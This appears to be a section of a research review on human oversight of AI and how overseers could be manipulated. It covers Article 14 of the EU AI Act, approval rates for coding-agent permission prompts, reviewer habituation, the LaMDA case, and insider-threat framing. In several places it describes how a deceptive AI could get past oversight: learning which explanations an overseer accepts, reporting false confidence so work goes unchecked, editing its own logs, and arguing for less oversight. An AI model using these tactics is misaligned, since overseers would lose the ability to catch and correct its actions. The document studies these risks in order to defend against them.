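There is much less research on people who oversee AI systems than on staff at help desks, hospitals or airports. The research consists mainly of a threat analysis, data on how users answer coding agents, and a few studies of reviewers. No published experiment appears to have followed professional oversight staff at work while an AI system tried to manipulate them, so conclusions about such manipulation are partly inferred from other jobs.

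### Four conditions for effective oversight

Ditz and colleagues took their four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. All four have to hold. For example, an overseer who recognises a dangerous action and wants to stop it will still fail if the stop command never reaches the system.

| Condition | What can undermine it | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Trust in false or outdated information about how the system behaves | Transparency about the system's parts and training data, red teaming |
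| Power to intervene | Dependence on a connection or permission that someone else can cut off | Network management, intrusion detection, red teaming |
| Self-control | Fatigue, fear, or falling for a trick that gives away a login | Training against manipulation, procedures for reporting threats, encryption, intrusion detection |
| Fitting intentions | Greed, resentment or loss of motivation | Anti-bribery training, rules on conflicts of interest, mandatory disclosure |

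The human weaknesses in the first two rows are an inference, because Ditz and colleagues mainly describe technical attacks on those conditions. For example, someone might tamper with a system's training data, leaving the overseer with a wrong idea of what the system will do. In red teaming, an independent group imitates attackers to find such problems before real attackers do.

An overseer can lose self-control through exhaustion or drunkenness as well as through a threat or a stolen login. Poor working conditions may also change an overseer's intentions without a bribe, by wearing down their motivation.

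Ditz and colleagues recommend training that includes simulated phishing and role play. The large workplace trials suggest that simulated phishing is a weak choice, although rehearsing how to handle a forged instruction or a threat might work better. Their six general measures leave out workload and rest, even though they recognise fatigue as a danger. They call the list a minimum and say that researchers still need to test how well such measures protect oversight.

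One example is a doctor who both uses and oversees an AI system that reads retina scans. An email that seems to come from the clinic's IT support could trick the doctor into giving away a login. Training helps only if the doctor spots the fake, whereas a security key would protect the login either way.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias.

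These duties mostly concern knowledge and the power to intervene. The article does not mention anyone deliberately manipulating the overseer. Its requirement about automation bias may achieve little by itself, because people can know about a bias and still fail to resist it. In Mackworth's experiments, urging people to pay attention did not help.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. It is unclear whether "separately" means that each person must decide without seeing the other's answer, which would avoid the main problem with double checks in hospitals. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under European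 or national law, which could exempt many of the most serious uses.

None of these duties applies yet. The original Act was due to apply in full by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

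Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, would usually not cover an AI company's own coding agents, because writing software is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The company therefore has to decide for itself how much oversight those agents need.

### How people answer approval prompts

Coding agents provide the most direct evidence about human approval because many of them ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

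A reviewer who approves almost every prompt may still be careful. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all prompts. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, researchers need to know which prompts are dangerous.

Anthropic hired a research company to run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits laboratory research on rare targets and declining attention, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

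The true rate could be higher among people working on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured, and they had no code of their own to lose. But 13.6% is a low rate for clearly dangerous commands, and a subtle attack would presumably be harder to catch.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions. The model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic makes the product, so it has an interest in this result. In the earlier article's tests, the automated check raised false alarms on only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

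These testers would also have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the model allowed. If the model and the testers had both checked every command, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful specialist might add much more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

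People seem to give broader questions more thought. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Many who reject a plan probably just want something done differently rather than having spotted a danger, but the difference still suggests that a company could get more useful human judgement by asking fewer, larger questions.

### When people stop the prompts

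Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding agent start with permission checks turned off. Almost half of the command-line version's active users have written a rule that automatically approves some commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything run.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking each time. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do, and some reports had both problems. For example, a prompt may show the name of an ordinary-looking script but not its contents, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully cannot tell whether to approve it.

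People who turn off approval prompts can still oversee an AI agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch the whole task instead of judging each step. It is unclear whether this catches more harmful actions, and an interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted or sent something.

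### Reviewing code written by AI

Code reviewers have more time than someone answering a prompt, but they may also relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers put less effort into their comments. Changes also waited longer for review.

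Better AI models could explain some of this, since reviewers should approve more changes if the code improves. However, the trend remained after the researchers allowed for the date of each review, and the typical size of a change stayed the same. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain the pattern better than a reasonable increase in trust alone. The approval rate can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many of the approved changes were faulty.

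Other evidence suggests that people have trouble judging code written with AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* describes research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes accepted passing tests as proof that it worked. Passing tests are much weaker evidence if the agent also wrote them. The paper also cites an experiment in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure.

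Levy and colleagues cite two recent studies in which people seemed bad at detecting deliberate sabotage in research, even with help from a language model. They also note that much work on controlling AI treats human reviewers as reliable but scarce, without considering that an AI system might try to influence them. If reviewers miss sabotage when nobody is trying to persuade them, they could miss more of it when given a convincing explanation.

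### How oversight feels to the person doing it

Overseers can lose interest even when no attacker is involved. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with 12 students and researchers who had experience grading exams. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, and the groups then designed a better interface for the job.

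Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves, but soon found that this was inefficient and that they could not finish in time. One said the layout led them back to old habits even though they knew they were supposed to oversee the AI. Some felt bored, tired or useless. One participant, who looked for answers to which the AI had given too many points, felt guilty about lowering students' grades. Another was happier looking for students the AI had failed unfairly.

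The groups wanted a clear role, more information about how the AI reached its decisions, a sense that their work mattered, and contact with other overseers. Contact could also improve security, because colleagues who regularly discuss odd cases may notice that an AI system is giving them different explanations. This is an inference, because the workshops did not include manipulation.

Some of the proposed designs could help a manipulative system. Two groups wanted the AI to seem more like a person, and Faas and colleagues warn that this might increase bias. One participant wanted to start with the grades the AI was least confident about. That makes sense with an honest system, but a deceptive one could report high confidence in the work it wanted people to skip, so overseers should also check some items at random.

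Two groups also decided not to ask for approval of every grade, so that people would look only for errors. This avoids repetitive clicking, but it means an overseer who does nothing accepts the AI's decision. This approach may suit exam grades, which people can correct later, better than an agent's irreversible actions.

The workshops show what a few people felt during a short exercise. They did not measure how many errors people caught, and the participants were not professional oversight staff.

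### The Google engineer and LaMDA

In an early case, an engineer became convinced that the AI system he was assigned to test was sentient, meaning that it had feelings of its own. Blake Lemoine, who worked at Google, began checking in autumn 2021 whether LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot system, used discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient after long conversations with it about subjects such as religion and rights.

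Lemoine raised his concerns inside Google, which reviewed and rejected them. In June 2022 the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then made his claim public, and Google dismissed him the following month. He said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had arranged for it to talk to one.

There is no good evidence that LaMDA was trying to manipulate Lemoine. It had learned from human writing and conversation, and some of his questions led it toward the answers it gave. Lemoine acted openly, published an edited conversation so that others could judge it, and said that his conclusion came from his religious beliefs, not a scientific test. Most AI researchers who commented thought he was wrong, but scientists and philosophers still disagree about how to tell whether an AI system is conscious.

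The case is still relevant to oversight, because conversation alone seems to have turned a tester into an advocate who acted on what he took to be the system's wishes. His intentions, one of the four conditions, changed without a bribe or a threat. The case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of no one else who had made such claims.

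A company also should not treat every sympathetic employee as a victim of manipulation, since an AI system might one day have interests that someone ought to defend. It could let employees raise concerns about those interests with people who do not control the system's access. Employees would then have an option besides ignoring the system's apparent wishes or acting on them alone.

### Treating an AI system as a possible insider

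Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that organisations should apply ideas from personnel security to AI. Personnel security aims to make sure that people with access to valuable things are trustworthy and stay that way. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity".

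They argue that an AI agent, like an employee, may be able to read private files, change code and learn how the organisation protects itself. Outsiders can try to recruit an employee, or to redirect an agent with hidden instructions or corrupted data. Ordinary cybersecurity is necessary, they argue, but it can't fully deal with a person or an agent that already has authorised access.

This suggests that oversight staff should give an agent the access it needs for a task, watch how it uses that access, and review the decision to grant it as the agent or its work changes. A good record would not entitle the agent to unlimited trust, just as the XZ Utils attacker's record should not have.

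The comparison has limits. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many personnel security practices have little empirical support, so there may be no proven method to apply to AI. Three of their four examples of AI insiders can also be explained without an intention to deceive. AI may be harder to vet than people because one model can run as thousands of copies with the same flaw, and some models may behave more cautiously when they recognise a test.

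### Why overseers may be easier to manipulate

The survey by Levy and colleagues showed that experts disagree about the danger. The claim that oversight staff are more exposed than other gatekeepers is mostly an inference from how they work.

A help-desk caller has one short conversation, whereas an AI system may deal with the same overseer every day. If the system keeps records of those conversations, it could learn which explanations that person accepts. It could also earn trust through honest work, as a human colleague would. Repeated contact can make people warier, as it did with the quiz takers, but only if they catch the system deceiving them.

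The AI system may also know more than the overseer about the action under review. An agent that has just written 2,000 lines of code can explain them immediately, while the reviewer would need hours to check the explanation. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that people usually signal the limits of what they know by hesitating or saying they are unsure. Current AI systems tend to sound equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say, so a reviewer loses a clue that is useful with honest colleagues.

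Dykstra notes that meetings, sign-offs and audits developed around the amount of work people can produce, and that AI agents can produce more than these checks can handle. A reviewer with 200 changes waiting already feels the urgency that an attacker on the telephone would have to create.

Commercial pressure adds to this. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. These users chose the mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase, but such figures give managers a reason to see careful approval as a delay. Reviewers then have the same incentive as help-desk attendants to challenge too few requests.

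Responsibility is also harder to assign. Dykstra points out that a company can question or discipline an employee who approves a change, but nobody is responsible for an AI agent's approval unless the company has decided who is. A person who gives the final approval after several AI checks might assume that the real checking has already been done.

### Why overseers may be easier to protect

An AI company also has advantages that most help desks lack, though it has to choose to use them. It can record everything an agent reads, writes and does, and compare the agent's explanation with its actions. If a reviewer approves something harmful, the company can look for similar approvals and find out what the reviewer saw. Ditz and colleagues warn that an AI system that can change its own logs could hide what it did, so the company should keep the records where the agent can't edit them.

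With complete records, a company can also measure how well reviewers perform during normal work. If it inserts harmless tests, as some airports do, it can learn how many each reviewer catches at different times of day.

Oversight teams can be far smaller than the 50,000 people Marks & Spencer had to worry about. If one person in 1,000 would comply with a particular trick, a team of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including one. A small team's advantage shrinks if an AI system can try many approaches on the same 20 people, or if one person's mistake is enough to cause serious harm.

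A company can also select people for a small team who understand the system, have the confidence to refuse, and do not report to the manager whose project they are reviewing. It can rotate them, limit their hours, and pay them for careful work instead of speed. Evidence from other jobs supports some of these choices, but nobody seems to have tested the combination on AI oversight staff.

The greatest advantage AI companies have over help desks may be that they can decide what an agent can show the person reviewing its work, whereas a help desk can't stop a caller from inventing a moving story. Anthropic's automated checker sees the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The designers removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the checker into a bad decision. Including the explanations and the material also made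 the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted.

The same design might help human reviewers, who could judge an action before reading the agent's reasons for it. But a reviewer who sees only a bare command may not understand it. It might be better to show reviewers a factual description of the action's effects, produced by software the agent does not control, and leave out the agent's arguments.

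Levy and colleagues describe other proposals, such as having software paraphrase an agent's messages before a person reads them. This could remove emotional or flattering wording, but it would not correct false claims. They also note that a poor attempt at persuasion can make an overseer more suspicious. A company could make use of this by having its monitoring software flag any message in which an agent argues for less oversight, and sending the message to a second reviewer who has never worked with that agent.
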